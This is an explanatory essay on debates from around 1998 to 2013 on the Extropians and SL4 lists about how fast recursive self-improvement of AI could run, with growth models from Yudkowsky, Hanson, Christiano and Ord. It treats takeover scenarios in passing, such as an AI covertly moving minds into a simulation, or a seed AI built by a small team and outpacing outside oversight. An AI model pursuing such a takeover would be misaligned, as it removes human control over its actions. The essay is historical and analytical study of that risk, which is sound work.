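# Early objections to fast recursive self-improvement: what skeptics on the Extropians and SL4 mailing lists argued, and how the arguments have fared

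## The mailing lists, the claim and the people who doubted it

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which a system's gains in ability make it better at producing further gains. The usual example is an AI that changes its own program to think better, then uses the better thinking to look for the next improvement. Around 2000, some members of two internet mailing lists, the Extropians list and SL4, believed that such a loop could take a machine from below human ability to far above it in days or weeks. Other members argued that it would take years, decades or longer.

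The members had their own vocabulary. A "seed AI" was an AI, at first less able than a human, designed to understand and redesign its own program. A "hard takeoff" was a rise from roughly human to vastly superhuman ability within hours, days or weeks. A "soft takeoff" was the same rise over years or decades, slow enough for society to react. "The Singularity" usually meant the arrival of smarter-than-human intelligence and the upheaval that would follow. A "Singularitarian" expected that upheaval and wanted to help bring it about safely.

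### From Good to Vinge

The British statistician I. J. Good set out the core of the claim in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines. It could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first such machine within the twentieth century. His argument leaves open how long each step takes, which could be an hour or a decade.

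The claim that self-improvement would be fast came from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, Vinge (1993) expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He argued by analogy that animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, while humans solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can run "what if" simulations in their heads. Machines that ran these simulations faster still would outpace humans in a similar way, and they would also make more intelligent machines on an even shorter time scale. Vinge guessed that the human era might end a month or two after superhuman intelligence arrived, or a day or two after.

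Vinge also distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-level mind running at high speed, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a better kind. Many later arguments relied on this distinction. Speed alone may never produce strong superhumanity, since a dog's mind running a thousand times faster is still a dog's mind. The paper also described how runaway improvement could fail to happen. If the brain turned out to be far more powerful than most researchers supposed, engineers might never automate the design work that better hardware needs, and hardware performance would level off.

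### Hanson's discussion of September 1998

Robin Hanson, then a health policy scholar at Berkeley and later an economist at George Mason University, thought people talked about the Singularity constantly but rarely examined it, so he organised *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998). He invited 34 people to comment, including Good, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler. Thirteen wrote comments, and Vinge replied to them. The Extropians list also held an open debate from 6 to 20 September 1998.

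The Extropians list belonged to the Extropy Institute, the hub of a transhumanist movement that wanted to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. Ben Goertzel's essay *The Extropian Creed* described the list as "hugely active" and put the number of subscribers to the movement's magazine at several thousand before it moved to the web in 1997. Talk of superhuman machines shocked nobody on the list, so hardly anyone spent time on whether such machines were possible.

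Hanson (1998), in *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, a post of 7 September, located the disagreement in timing. He wrote that most thoughtful people would grant that our descendants, given a billion years to improve their technology, might well build superhuman AI and live in a world we can barely picture. Vinge expected the first such machines within decades and the transformation within a few years of them. Hanson could find an analogy to support that timing, but no analysis.

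Hanson had hoped that Vinge would flesh out and defend the claim, but would settle for a consensus that Vinge had not backed it with a coherent analysis. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist in his late teens and the list's most forceful advocate of a hard takeoff, offered to defend it instead. "Vinge is _busy_," Yudkowsky replied on 11 September in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman* (1998), adding that his own analysis, if coherent, should count too. Hanson objected that Yudkowsky's assumptions were too unusual to stand in for Vinge's. Vinge replied on 16 September with a ranking of scenarios that put a very hard takeoff first. The second scenario was no Singularity at all, because people never get beyond software engineering and fail to manage complexity. Hanson conceded the same day that the attempt at a focused debate had failed, since Vinge's views on speed were opinions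 that Vinge did not mean to defend.

One late exchange suggests how few people were involved. Yudkowsky had written that he could not think of a major technologist in the field who had heard of the "Strong Singularity" and preferred the soft one. Hanson asked why, if so many people agreed, he could find no published analysis in favour of explosive growth. McCluskey (1998), in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, doubted that more than half a dozen people met Yudkowsky's criteria for an informed opinion. The complaint about missing analysis was fair, but it also applied to the doubters, since most of their case in 1998 was a few pages of informal prose.

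### The Singularity Institute and SL4

Yudkowsky responded in April 1999 by using the Extropians list to announce a separate one for Singularitarians, people "interested in bringing about the Singularity, as fast as possible" (*LIST: Singularitarians*). Applicants had to register, and he warned that he would turn some of them down. In a longer document that followed, *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) proposed a seed AI that would start out "dumber than human" and repeatedly redesign itself, using each gain in intelligence to make the next, until it passed human ability. The target date was 2010, and preferably 2005. He did not say either date was likely, but set them as deadlines because he feared that weapons based on molecular nanotechnology (hypothetical machines that build things atom by atom) would otherwise arrive first and might wipe out humanity.

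The first version of the plan called for an open-source industry to share the work of building the AI. In July 2000 Yudkowsky and his supporters founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and in a note added to the plan, Yudkowsky replaced the industry with a private research team, saying that a seed AI might need fewer resources than he had thought. This made the argument about speed more important, because if a few programmers could start the loop of self-improvement and it ran in days, nobody outside the team would have time to object. The Institute's first bulletin, *The SIAI Voice*, which Emerson (2004) posted to SL4, still gave the aim as building the world's first artificial general intelligence, a "seed AI" with values friendly to people.

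This circle talked on the SL4 mailing list. The name stands for "Shock Level 4", from Yudkowsky's scale of how startling ideas about future technology are to people new to them. A former member recalls in *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* that the list split off from Extropians so that people could discuss the most shocking ideas coherently, and that general AI was the biggest of them. Many date the list to 2001, but Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates its first email to 6 February 2000. The list was busy by 19 April 2001, when Arctic Fox (2001), in *Making HAL Your Pal*, referred Extropians readers to its archive for recent discussion of seed AI.

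SL4 was a narrower forum than its parent, the Extropians list. Yudkowsky explained in a chat announcement, *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, that members usually preferred advanced topics to going over the basics again. SL4's website recommended the chat room, which it described as "sometimes newbie-friendly", in contrast to the list. A doubter on SL4 was therefore usually someone who had already accepted most of the basic ideas.

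The surviving record is incomplete. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* counts about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 people over roughly eight years. The old list then broke down for technical reasons, and its successor's archive begins about a year and a half after the first archive ends. Most of the links in the old posts are dead, so the essays under discussion are often missing. A few prolific posters, especially Yudkowsky, dominate the threads on takeoff, and many of the surviving objections are replies to him that follow his order and use his terms. The archives are good evidence of what particular people argued on particular days, but poor evidence of what "the Extropians" believed.

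### What the doubters expected instead

In April 2002 a member who signed himself spike described a scenario at the fast end of the range, which he attributed to Yudkowsky and his allies. In the last few minutes before the Singularity, an emerging AI writes all the remaining software itself, then moves every thinking creature into a simulation without anyone noticing. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: singularity logic loop*, answered that any superintelligence worthy of the name could do that. Spike was less sure that events would go so smoothly. A few months earlier, in *how shall the singularity take off?*, he had wondered whether some machines might turn against further progress, as some people do, and so produce a soft takeoff or a string of "failed Spikelets".

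Peter Voss, who ran a company that was trying to build general AI, held the view closest to Yudkowsky's. Voss (2006) described one camp that expected the Singularity within 24 hours of a working seed AI and another that expected twenty to fifty years of gradual development, and predicted a "firm take-off" of months. He thought practical limits on redesigning systems and installing hardware would slow the process, but not enough for the law or society to keep up. He also expected general AI in less than ten years, and his company projected three to six. Both dates passed without it. Whether he counts as a doubter depends on the definition of "hard takeoff". LessWrong's later wiki entry *ai takeoff* extends the term to cover months, which would make him a believer. Under the older usage of hours, days or weeks, he was a moderate.

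Goertzel, an AI researcher with his own design, expected what he called a "semi-hard takeoff". Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, expected the Singularity to come years or even decades after the first intelligent machines.

Max More, the philosopher who co-founded the Extropy Institute, allowed for more time than any of them. In his 1998 comment on Vinge, he had no doubt that people would build human-level AI, but he thought that enormous improvements in intelligence after that might take years, decades or even centuries. He argued that even a sudden superintelligence would have to work through people, companies and institutions that move at their own pace, so he predicted a surge rather than the break Vinge expected. He noted that sceptics usually doubted human-level AI instead. Vinge agreed, saying that most people he talked to balked at human-level AI but,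 once they accepted it, accepted the leap beyond it without much trouble.

Hanson instead expected better minds to be one more input to a world economy that grows as a whole. Trade and imitation would spread one group's gains to others, so no single machine would pull away from the rest. He accepted that the next century would probably bring many new kinds of mind, including human minds copied into computers and sped up. When Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, suggested that computers might supply most of the world's thinking within a few decades, Hanson used the hardware trends of the time to estimate how fast the economy would then grow. He found that it would double roughly every two years, which is extremely fast for an economy but still much slower than an intelligence explosion.

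Finney is hard to place on either side. In the 1998 debate he often defended Vinge against Hanson, arguing that computers might have been too weak until then to affect the pace of progress and could pass a threshold later. But he pictured computing power overtaking human brainpower over decades, with new ideas leaving the laboratories faster than society could absorb them. Some people would push ahead while others hung back, and he called the resulting strain "social shear".

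Two other regulars disputed the shape of the process and the method more than the speed. Billy Brown expected self-improvement to come in jumps separated by plateaus. Eugen Leitl, one of Hanson's 34 invitees, rejected Yudkowsky's project because he saw no hope for an AI written by hand. He still took the danger seriously, because he feared an AI evolved by letting programs vary and compete on very large computers.

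### Goertzel and Hibbard, May 2003

A quarrel about safety showed why the disagreement mattered in practice. Hibbard had criticised the Singularity Institute's plan for keeping an AI friendly and wanted governments to regulate AI. Members of SL4 had been arguing about this in several threads when, on 23 May 2003, Goertzel suggested that the key division was over how AI would arrive. Some people thought a hard takeoff reasonably likely, through a radical insight in AI design and a lucky run of self-improvement in one system. Others expected researchers to approach real AI gradually, which would leave time for regulation and careful peer review. Goertzel thought Hibbard's proposals made sense if progress was gradual, while much of what the Institute said made more sense if a hard takeoff was likely. He added that his own projection, a semi-hard takeoff, was not very reassuring.

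Hibbard (2003), in *RE: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, replied three days later and agreed that intelligence would at some point increase very quickly to very high levels. But he thought the first intelligent machines might be decades away, because no current research was making real progress on what he called the grounding problem. A machine cannot reason intelligently about horses unless it connects the word "horse" to the sight, sound, smell and touch of horses. He expected further development to take years or decades after those first machines, because difficult technical problems would remain and a mind needs experience before it can use its intelligence well. Humans take decades to mature, higher animals generally take longer than lower ones, and a superintelligence might need even more experience.

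The argument from maturity is the weaker of the two. Hibbard conceded that a machine might learn faster than a person, and he did not consider that many copies of one machine could gather experience in parallel and pool it.

Hibbard's position on regulation followed from his timetable for the Singularity. He argued that regulation would be pointless if the Singularity came before the public and the government could act, but that they would regulate AI if they had time. Decades of science fiction had taught people to fear intelligent machines, and he thought voters would no more accept unregulated AI than unregulated nuclear power. He also doubted that a project could stay hidden for long in a rich, open country full of whistle-blowers. He opposed regulating AI at the stage it had reached in 2003, when he saw many experiments but nothing close to real intelligence, and he expected the push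 for rules to come once machines began to surprise people. Someone who expected a takeoff in days could accept all of this and still conclude that the only safeguard worth having was one the programmers built in beforehand.

### Where the loop might slow

Because so much depended on speed, the doubters looked for steps that would slow the loop. In each cycle, the AI has to find a change to its own program that would make it more able, check that the improvement is real, and write the change into a large piece of software without breaking the rest. It needs hardware to run the result, and for some kinds of knowledge it needs physical experiments, which can't be rushed. The gain then has to be large enough to make the next cycle at least as quick as the last, even though the easiest improvements have already been made. The doubters raised a separate objection to each of these steps, and they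 also objected to the loop as a whole because nobody had ever built a system that completed it.

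## How the self-improvement loop was supposed to run

In Hanson's 1998 discussion, Max More doubted that human-level AI would lead at once to drastically superhuman AI. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, called this the best objection anyone had raised, because it was a question about how minds work and so had an answer. His attempt to write down the answer grew into a separate document, *Coding a Transhuman AI*. *Singularity Analysis* gives a shorter version, a model of a seed AI with three quantities.

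### Intelligence, efficiency and power

Power is the computing hardware the AI can use. Efficiency is how much intelligence its program gets out of a given amount of power. Together they determine the AI's intelligence, which in turn affects efficiency, because a smarter AI is better at optimising its own code.

Yudkowsky treated computing power as roughly fixed in the short run. It would rise only over months, with Moore's Law (the steady doubling of the computing power a dollar buys), until the AI was clever enough to improve circuit designs or help build nanotechnology. Early on, the loop would run through software alone. A gain in intelligence would let the AI make its program more efficient, and the more efficient program would be more intelligent on the same hardware.

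Whether the loop keeps going depends on how much efficiency each gain in intelligence adds. If it adds very little, the gains shrink until the AI is stuck at what Yudkowsky called a bottleneck. The AI might get past it by searching ten times as widely at a tenth of the speed, but perhaps not if the fault lay deep in its architecture. If each gain adds enough efficiency to produce another gain at least as large, the AI has reached the "Transcend Point" and its intelligence rises sharply in a "snap". At a higher level, the "Singularity Point", the AI improves its hardware as well as its software. Yudkowsky left open whether the process would then continue forever, reach infinity in a finite time, or stop unimaginably far above human intelligence.

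He expected a seed AI to go through several bottlenecks and snaps, and he guessed that the last serious bottleneck would be understanding its own architecture. An AI with that understanding could write new abilities or design a better AI outright, instead of only tuning the parts it already had. His one precedent was Douglas Lenat's self-modifying program EURISKO, which could not program new domains for itself, and he said he attached "no great force" to his guess about the last bottleneck. Overall, he estimated that the decisive snap would begin below human level, pass it quickly, and halt only when the AI was intelligent enough to build new infrastructure fast. If so, the AI would reach More's human level in the middle of a snap, with no particular reason to stop there.

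Yudkowsky also argued that the term "human-level" was misleading, because a machine with every human ability would also have a computer's speed and precision, and so would already be well beyond human. He imagined joining Garry Kasparov to Deep Blue, the chess computer that had beaten him the year before. The combined player could wonder how to get a queen to a certain square and check a million moves in a fraction of a second. Yudkowsky expected an even larger advantage in programming. People have a visual cortex for seeing shapes but nothing comparable for code, so they write programs much as a blind person might paint. An AI with a "codic cortex" would perceive code directly and would soon program better than the people who had made it.

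This is a good reply if the machine matches people at everything. But a machine could be far better than people at some parts of AI research and far worse at others, and so perform at about human level overall. Yudkowsky also considered this case, describing an AI that had only part of a human mind and needed its machine speed just to keep up. That AI's "human-level" rating already includes its speed, so the speed can't be counted again as an extra advantage.

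### What Yudkowsky conceded

Yudkowsky repeatedly writes in the essay that "Max More, as I said, could be right". One reason is that all humans have roughly the same level of intelligence, which might be a coincidence or might mark a bottleneck that stops every kind of mind in the same place. Yudkowsky admitted that his own "Algernon's Law" seemed to support More. It holds that any simple, major boost to human intelligence must carry some evolutionary disadvantage, or evolution would already have made it.

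He answered that an unconscious process under genetic direction, not the person, wires the human brain, and that this process does not improve when the person gets smarter. Humans have therefore never run the loop, so their shared level of intelligence is poor evidence of where a machine that did run it would stop. This weakens the case for a ceiling at human level but does not rule one out.

The other reason was hardware, because nobody knew how much computing power a seed AI would need. If the first one was so inefficient that it needed a hundred times the power of a human brain, then once it became as efficient as a brain, it could match its old intelligence with 1% of its hardware and use the other 99% to become smarter. But if human programmers did better than evolution, they might get human-level performance from a tenth of the brain's power, and that AI would have no spare hardware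 to use. Yudkowsky thought it could stay at the human level for years, through two or three more doublings of computing power, before it broke through. He put the upper limit at ten years.

He gave no calculation for the ten years. At the usual eighteen months per doubling, two or three doublings take three to four and a half years, so the limit includes a margin. It is still a large concession, because ten years with human-level machines would give society much of the warning that people expecting a soft takeoff predicted. The model also has the odd implication that the worse the first programmers are at their job, the more spare hardware their AI has when it learns to do that job properly, and the more abrupt the takeoff.

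### Weak and strong self-improvement

Hanson asked what the model was based on, if not experience with other kinds of growth in intelligence. He pointed out that people had been improving themselves for a hundred thousand years, mostly through many small gains spread across a whole society. Yudkowsky answered on the Extropians list on 8 September 1998: "I designed the thing and this is how I think it will work". He thought the analogy failed because evolution optimises humans, whereas a seed AI optimises itself.

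In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) called a process weakly self-improving if the improver stays the same while the material it works on builds on itself. His main example is human culture. Each piece of knowledge makes further knowledge easier to acquire, so culture grows roughly exponentially, but the brains acquiring it have hardly changed. In a strongly self-improving process, each improvement also makes the improver better.

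Yudkowsky had used the distinction between weak and strong self-improvement on SL4 in February 2002, when Goertzel proposed three grades of self-modification. At the lowest grade, the human one, a brain learns new ways of thinking but its basic learning mechanisms stay fixed. A brain at the middle grade could add new neurotransmitters or change how its neurons conduct signals, and one at the top grade could rebuild itself molecule by molecule. Yudkowsky classed the human grade as weak and the other two as strong. He quoted a passage saying that past exponential growth does not set a minimum speed for the early stages of strong self-improvement or a maximum speed for the later ones.

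Yudkowsky called strong self-improvement a "mixed blessing", since an AI that starts out dim is also dim at improving itself, so human programmers would have to do nearly all the early work. He had meanwhile come to reject More's objection more firmly. In 1998 he had briefly thought a stall at human level "almost inevitable", but by 2002 he thought it would take too much of a coincidence. He argued that *Homo sapiens* was just the first species clever enough for rapid cultural growth, and that whatever limits evolution met with neurons need not apply to programmers working with transistors. He also wrote that nobody knew where open-ended self-improvement would begin or how fast it would then go.

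The distinction does undermine simple extrapolation from history, but it doesn't provide another way to make forecasts. It is also a matter of degree in practice. In Yudkowsky's account, the AI takes over its design one component at a time, and when it has taken over only a few, it contributes little compared with the programmers. People and AI therefore improve the AI together during a stage between the two pure cases, and the definition is consistent with that stage lasting a week or thirty years.

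### The arithmetic of the loop

Suppose an AI's first cycle of self-improvement adds 10 points to its score on some measure of intelligence. If each later gain is half the one before, the gains run 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and their total approaches 20 points. If each gain is nine tenths of the one before, the total approaches 100. If g is the ratio of each gain to the one before, the total approaches 10 ÷ (1 − g) whenever g is below 1. When g is exactly 1, every cycle adds 10 points and growth never stops. When g is above 1, growth accelerates. At g = 1.1, ten cycles add about 159 points and fifty add about 11,600.

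Yudkowsky's Transcend Point is where g reaches 1. A loop that falls short of it can still improve a great deal, since at g = 0.99 the total is 1,000 points. A loop that "fizzles" could therefore still stop above the human level.

These sums count cycles and leave out time. The usual way to bring time in is the growth equation that Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, takes as his starting point:

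dI/dt = k·I^p

Here, I is the AI's intelligence or some other measure of its ability, dI/dt is how fast that measure is rising, and k sets the overall pace. The exponent p matters most because it determines how much a gain in ability speeds up further gains. The table shows an AI that starts at 100 points and at first grows at a rate of 10% a year.

| Exponent p | Years to reach 200 | Years to reach 400 | Years to reach 800 |
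|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 8.3 | 20.0 | 36.6 |
| 1 | 6.9 | 13.9 | 20.8 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 8.8 |

When p is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. When p equals 1, every doubling takes the same time, which is exponential growth. When p is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the curve reaches infinity at a definite date, which is year ten in the bottom row. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite, but the equation may still describe a long stretch of growth before some factor it leaves out becomes dominant.

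The AI keeps improving at any value of p, though only slowly when p is negative. Growth would stop only with a ceiling or a drag, which this equation does not include. Whether p is above or below 1 depends on how quickly research runs into diminishing returns, which economists try to estimate with the returns parameter r.

### Does the loop have to fizzle or explode?

Yudkowsky expected an abrupt takeoff mainly because he thought the loop had no stable middle speed. In his September 1998 reply to Hanson, he argued that each gain in intelligence either yields enough efficiency to keep the loop going or does not, so progress is either very easy or very hard. He called this "inherently unbalanced" and expected slow improvement only when people intervened or added computing power. But people building an AI do both all the time, so his own model allows steady progress for as long as humans do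 most of the work.

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints a blog argument from late 2008 in which Yudkowsky made the case more fully. He compared recursion to buying more bonds with the interest on a bond, so that the income compounds instead of staying the same every year. Natural selection, he argued, had improved brains at a steady or slightly accelerating pace without itself getting smarter. Human brains had then produced knowledge and technology at an exponential pace or faster while staying roughly the same themselves. A self-rewriting AI would use the knowledge it produced to improve its own intelligence, and he thought the result "should either flatline or blow up". A gradual takeoff would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns to pass through an "extremely narrow soft-takeoff keyhole".

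One of his examples of flatlining was an optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster. It can speed itself up once by optimizing its own code, perhaps by 50%, but repeating the process brings no further gain.

The bond is an awkward illustration for him because a reinvested bond does neither. At 3% a year, it keeps doubling about every 23 years. Exponential growth does require p to be exactly 1, but values close to 1 give nearly the same curve for a long time. With the starting figures from the table, the first doubling takes 6.7 years at p = 1.1 and 7.2 years at p = 0.9, and the explosion at p = 1.1 arrives only after a century. An observer could therefore watch the growth for decades without knowing whether p was above or below 1.

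Phil Goetz, commenting on the original post, called the claim its most important and controversial one and wanted better support for it. He wrote that the intuition was convincing only if the process had no negative feedback, meaning nothing that slowed growth more strongly as growth sped up. Yudkowsky asked him for an example other than diminishing returns, which Yudkowsky thought history had nearly ruled out. The only one Yudkowsky could think of was bureaucracy, which tends to expand in good times and hold an economy back, and he did not see why an AI would not remove such an obstacle.

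An AI could perhaps get past an obstacle inside its own program, but the doubters mostly had outside obstacles in mind. If an AI's software improves faster than the supply of chips, for instance, progress slows to the pace of the chip factories and picks up again as new chips arrive. Such feedback can keep growth at a moderate speed without fine-tuning, so the range of conditions that produce moderate growth may be a good deal wider than Yudkowsky supposed.

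When Yudkowsky wrote in his next post that nobody could calculate the course of a hard takeoff, a commenter called Phil, presumably Goetz again, asked how he could then rule out a gradual one. Yudkowsky replied with a more modest claim, that possible speeds cover an enormous range and only a small part of it would count as gradual, just as most places in the universe are far too hot or too cold to live in. Phil answered that the speed of an AI project is not a random draw from that range, because humans do all the early work, possibly for many years, and the AI then depends for a time on a human economy to make its parts. In I. J. Good's loop, each machine designs a better one, but people design the first at their own pace, which makes a gradual takeoff more likely than the temperature analogy suggests.

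### Christiano's case for a continuous takeoff

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, developed similar ideas into a fuller theory in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to make than the thing itself, so it comes first. By his argument, before anyone builds an AI that is superb at improving AI, someone will build a mediocre one, and that one will already speed up research.

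Scott Alexander (2022), in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, reports Christiano's testable prediction that world output, which now takes about 25 years to double, will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three. He and Yudkowsky both believed in runaway growth but disagreed about whether a sudden jump would come first.

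Yudkowsky replied with a comparison he had used in 2008. In a nuclear chain reaction, each neutron sets off fissions that release more neutrons. The reaction dies out if each neutron leads to an average of 0.999 more, but grows without limit if the average is 1.001. He argued that a tiny change in the AI could likewise make an enormous difference to the result. He added that the stage when the AI is mediocre at improving itself might be very short. Humans went from being mediocre at improving their own mental systems to building crude AI in 10,000 years, a very short time by the standards of evolution.

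The comparison with a reactor is correct, but it depends on the number of rounds. If the first gain is 10 points and each later gain is 0.999 times the one before, the loop has added 952 points after 100 rounds. If the multiplier is 1.001, it has added 1,051. The totals differ greatly only after thousands of rounds, reaching about 9,900 and 1.5 million after 5,000. A reactor can complete 5,000 rounds in minutes. If one round of AI research took a month, the first 100 rounds would take more than eight years, and during that time the loop that eventually levels off and the one that keeps accelerating would look much alike.

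Alexander doubted the metaphor for a different reason, which was that discoveries, unlike neutrons, do not get lost. Any AI that can keep improving itself at all is therefore "critical" in a sense, and the question is whether each discovery comes sooner than the one before. He read Christiano as saying that the loop had already begun, because programmers could use Codex, an early code-writing model, to do AI research a little faster. He imagined Christiano answering Yudkowsky that the human labour behind each breakthrough shrinks towards nothing as models improve, so removing the last of it does not change much.

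That last step is open to dispute. If a few essential tasks resisted automation for years, the people doing them would hold up everything else, and progress could jump when a machine finally took over those tasks. Yudkowsky's view depends on roughly this kind of gap. Alexander thought such a gap was possible, but he believed anyone predicting one should offer specific evidence, and he saw none.

### How long each cycle takes

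None of Yudkowsky's three quantities measures how long one cycle of self-improvement takes. In 1998 he allowed that an AI might be slow enough for people to watch the snap "in slow motion". Ord calls the length of a cycle the generation time and argues that it matters more to the shape of an explosion than the size of each gain does.

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, so every gain immediately contributes to further improvement. In reality, a developer has to design, train and test a new system before it can help with the next one. If every cycle takes the same time, growth cannot reach infinity in a finite time, however large the gains, because only a finite number of cycles fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount.

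Growth becomes vertical only if the cycles themselves shrink towards zero fast enough. Ord takes an example from Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI theory who modelled the problem in 1985. Suppose AIs take over the work of making computers faster, and run on the computers they improve. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If every doubling took two years, only two would fit into the same period.

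Ord proves that vertical growth requires both that the lengths of all the cycles add up to a finite time and that the gains add up to an infinite total. If the nth cycle takes 1/n of a year, the cycles keep getting shorter but their lengths still add up to infinity, so even enormous gains do not produce a vertical curve. If the nth cycle takes 1/n^1.01 of a year, which is only slightly shorter, the total time is finite, and small, shrinking gains are enough as long as they still add up to infinity.

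Besides fizzling or exploding, self-improvement can grow faster than exponentially without reaching infinity in finite time. In continuous models, this happens only in a narrow range of cases, such as dI/dt = I·log I, where growth is an exponential of an exponential. Ord finds that when the loop runs in separate steps, this kind of growth becomes the normal result whenever returns are strong and the generation time cannot fall to zero.

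He thinks the generation time is very unlikely to come close to zero. Redesigning the software wrapped around a model may take seconds, but a better wrapper can improve an unchanged model only to a limited extent. Improving how developers train a model takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades. In the explosion he sketches, growth starts as an exponential at human speed, accelerates as AI shortens the generation time, becomes a much faster exponential once that time can shrink no further, and then levels off.

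Ord concludes that, without strong assumptions about the form of the equation, returns measured over a limited period can neither confirm an explosion nor rule one out. For example, monthly growth rates of 10%, then 20%, then 30% would not produce a vertical curve if the pattern continued, though they might look like the approach to one. He also says that growth can be dangerous without being explosive. If AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

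The takeoff in days that the lists argued about would require either an enormous gain from each of a few cycles or cycles that took hours or less. Short cycles were a natural assumption in 1998, when Yudkowsky pictured a seed AI as a program that read its own code, rewrote it and compiled the result. That assumption is harder to make for an AI whose successor needs months of training.

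## Diminishing returns to intelligence

A self-improvement loop slows down if the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than the AI's ability to find them. Hanson raised this problem in a September 1998 message, which Yudkowsky quoted and answered in *Human AI to superhuman* (1998).

Hanson based the argument on the hundred thousand years people had already spent improving themselves. Smarter people were better at making any given improvement, but their predecessors had already made the easiest ones, and he thought the two effects counteracted each other. The growth was also social, because a whole economy improved together rather than a single creature improving itself. Big, easy improvements were very rare, so most growth came from accumulating small ones. Hanson added that people who tried to write AI programs had learned much the same. He asked why an isolated seed AI should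 find "a very long stream of easy big win improvements" in its own design.

He also doubted Vinge's assumption that faster processors speed up progress. Computers had become enormously faster, but progress had not sped up by economists' usual measures, such as the growth of world output. Vinge's dates also depended on how much faster processors would help, which Vinge had not specified. Finney suggested that computers had so far been too weak to matter. That would explain why progress had not accelerated, but it also postponed any test of Vinge's idea.

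### Breakthroughs and bottlenecks

Yudkowsky replied that none of these precedents had the right structure, because the improvements came from evolution, an outside process. He accepted Hanson's lessons for human genetic evolution, but only over the last 50,000 years. Over longer timescales, he saw long periods of stability followed by sudden leaps, such as the rise of the Cro-Magnons.

He saw a similar pattern in the history of AI, which had a few big wins, such as neural nets, the speech-understanding program HEARSAY II and Lenat's EURISKO, in a "vast wasteland of useless failures". Improvement was slow and steady where researchers had the right principles but too little computing power, as in voice recognition. He expected programmers to spend a long time adding computers and adjusting the code before their AI made its great breakthrough. But if progress was already jerky without feedback,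 he saw no reason to think feedback would make it slow and smooth.

Much of this misses Hanson's point, because Hanson had written about societies and Yudkowsky mostly answered about genes. Economies improve from within, as people use their tools, laws and research methods to make better ones. Hanson had also noted that some growth comes from finding easier ways to change society. Yudkowsky's later distinction between weak and strong self-improvement gives a better answer, which is that human brains stayed the same while societies improved. That is a reason to think a machine might search for improvements better than people do, but it leaves open how quickly improvements become harder to find. Breakthroughs also don't make a takeoff in days more likely if long bottlenecks separate them, and human researchers took decades to produce the advances on Yudkowsky's list.

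Hanson's argument has gaps too. He argued that better searchers would face harder searches, but he didn't show which effect would be larger once the searchers could redesign themselves. And even if growth needs a society, an AI that can run thousands of copies of itself might form one. Three days later Hanson complained that Yudkowsky's analysis was so opaque that people discussing it spent most of their time trying to understand it. Neither man had quantified the returns to intelligence.

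### UberTool and Engelbart

Hanson and Yudkowsky took up the question again in their 2008 debate. Hanson began with groups of tools that help improve one another, as when better machine tools make better measuring instruments, which make better machine tools. Sometimes such a group goes through a "storm" of mutual improvement, but these usually run out quickly. He counted at most three in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

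He then imagined a company called UberTool that would work in private, keeping its best tools to itself and using them to make better ones, and would emerge only when it could dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of success.

Hanson's nearest real example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers as a rapidly improving set of tools for thinking. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart never claimed that the team would take over the world, and it did not come close. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s, and its tools had not made it radically productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson doubted that an early look at modern software would have helped the team much. He thought most tools need "thousands of small insights" as well as a few key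 ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky thought the comparison should be between the brains of animals and those of humans, who did take over the world. He attributed the difference to what he called recursivity, or how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. A computer mouse makes an engineer a little faster but doesn't change the engineer's brain. Hanson replied that he could not see why an AI's early wins should help it win again any more than a human team's did.

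Engelbart's team is weak evidence by itself, since a project that loses its funding may fail for reasons unrelated to diminishing returns. The claim about small insights is more useful because people can check it against how AI research proceeds. If progress depends on thousands of modest discoveries, a small isolated project starts at a disadvantage, but an AI that could make thousands of them itself would avoid that problem.

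### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) made returns the central question. An AI can use its thinking to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, all of which let it think more. He called the gain from this "returns on cognitive reinvestment". He also quoted the philosopher David Chalmers's version of the question, which asks whether a given increase in a system's intelligence produces an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

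One of the three possibilities Yudkowsky described is an "intelligence fizzle", in which performance rises only with the logarithm of the work put in, because the search for improvements is exponentially large. If 1,000 units of work produce 9.97 units of improvement (the base-2 logarithm of 1,000), adding those units to the next round of work raises the yield to just 9.98, and later rounds barely raise it further. Even millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would then achieve little more than one.

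An "intelligence combustion" is roughly the faster, economy-wide growth that Hanson expected, in which no single AI pulls ahead. An "intelligence explosion" requires returns that are well above the break-even point and that arrive quickly.

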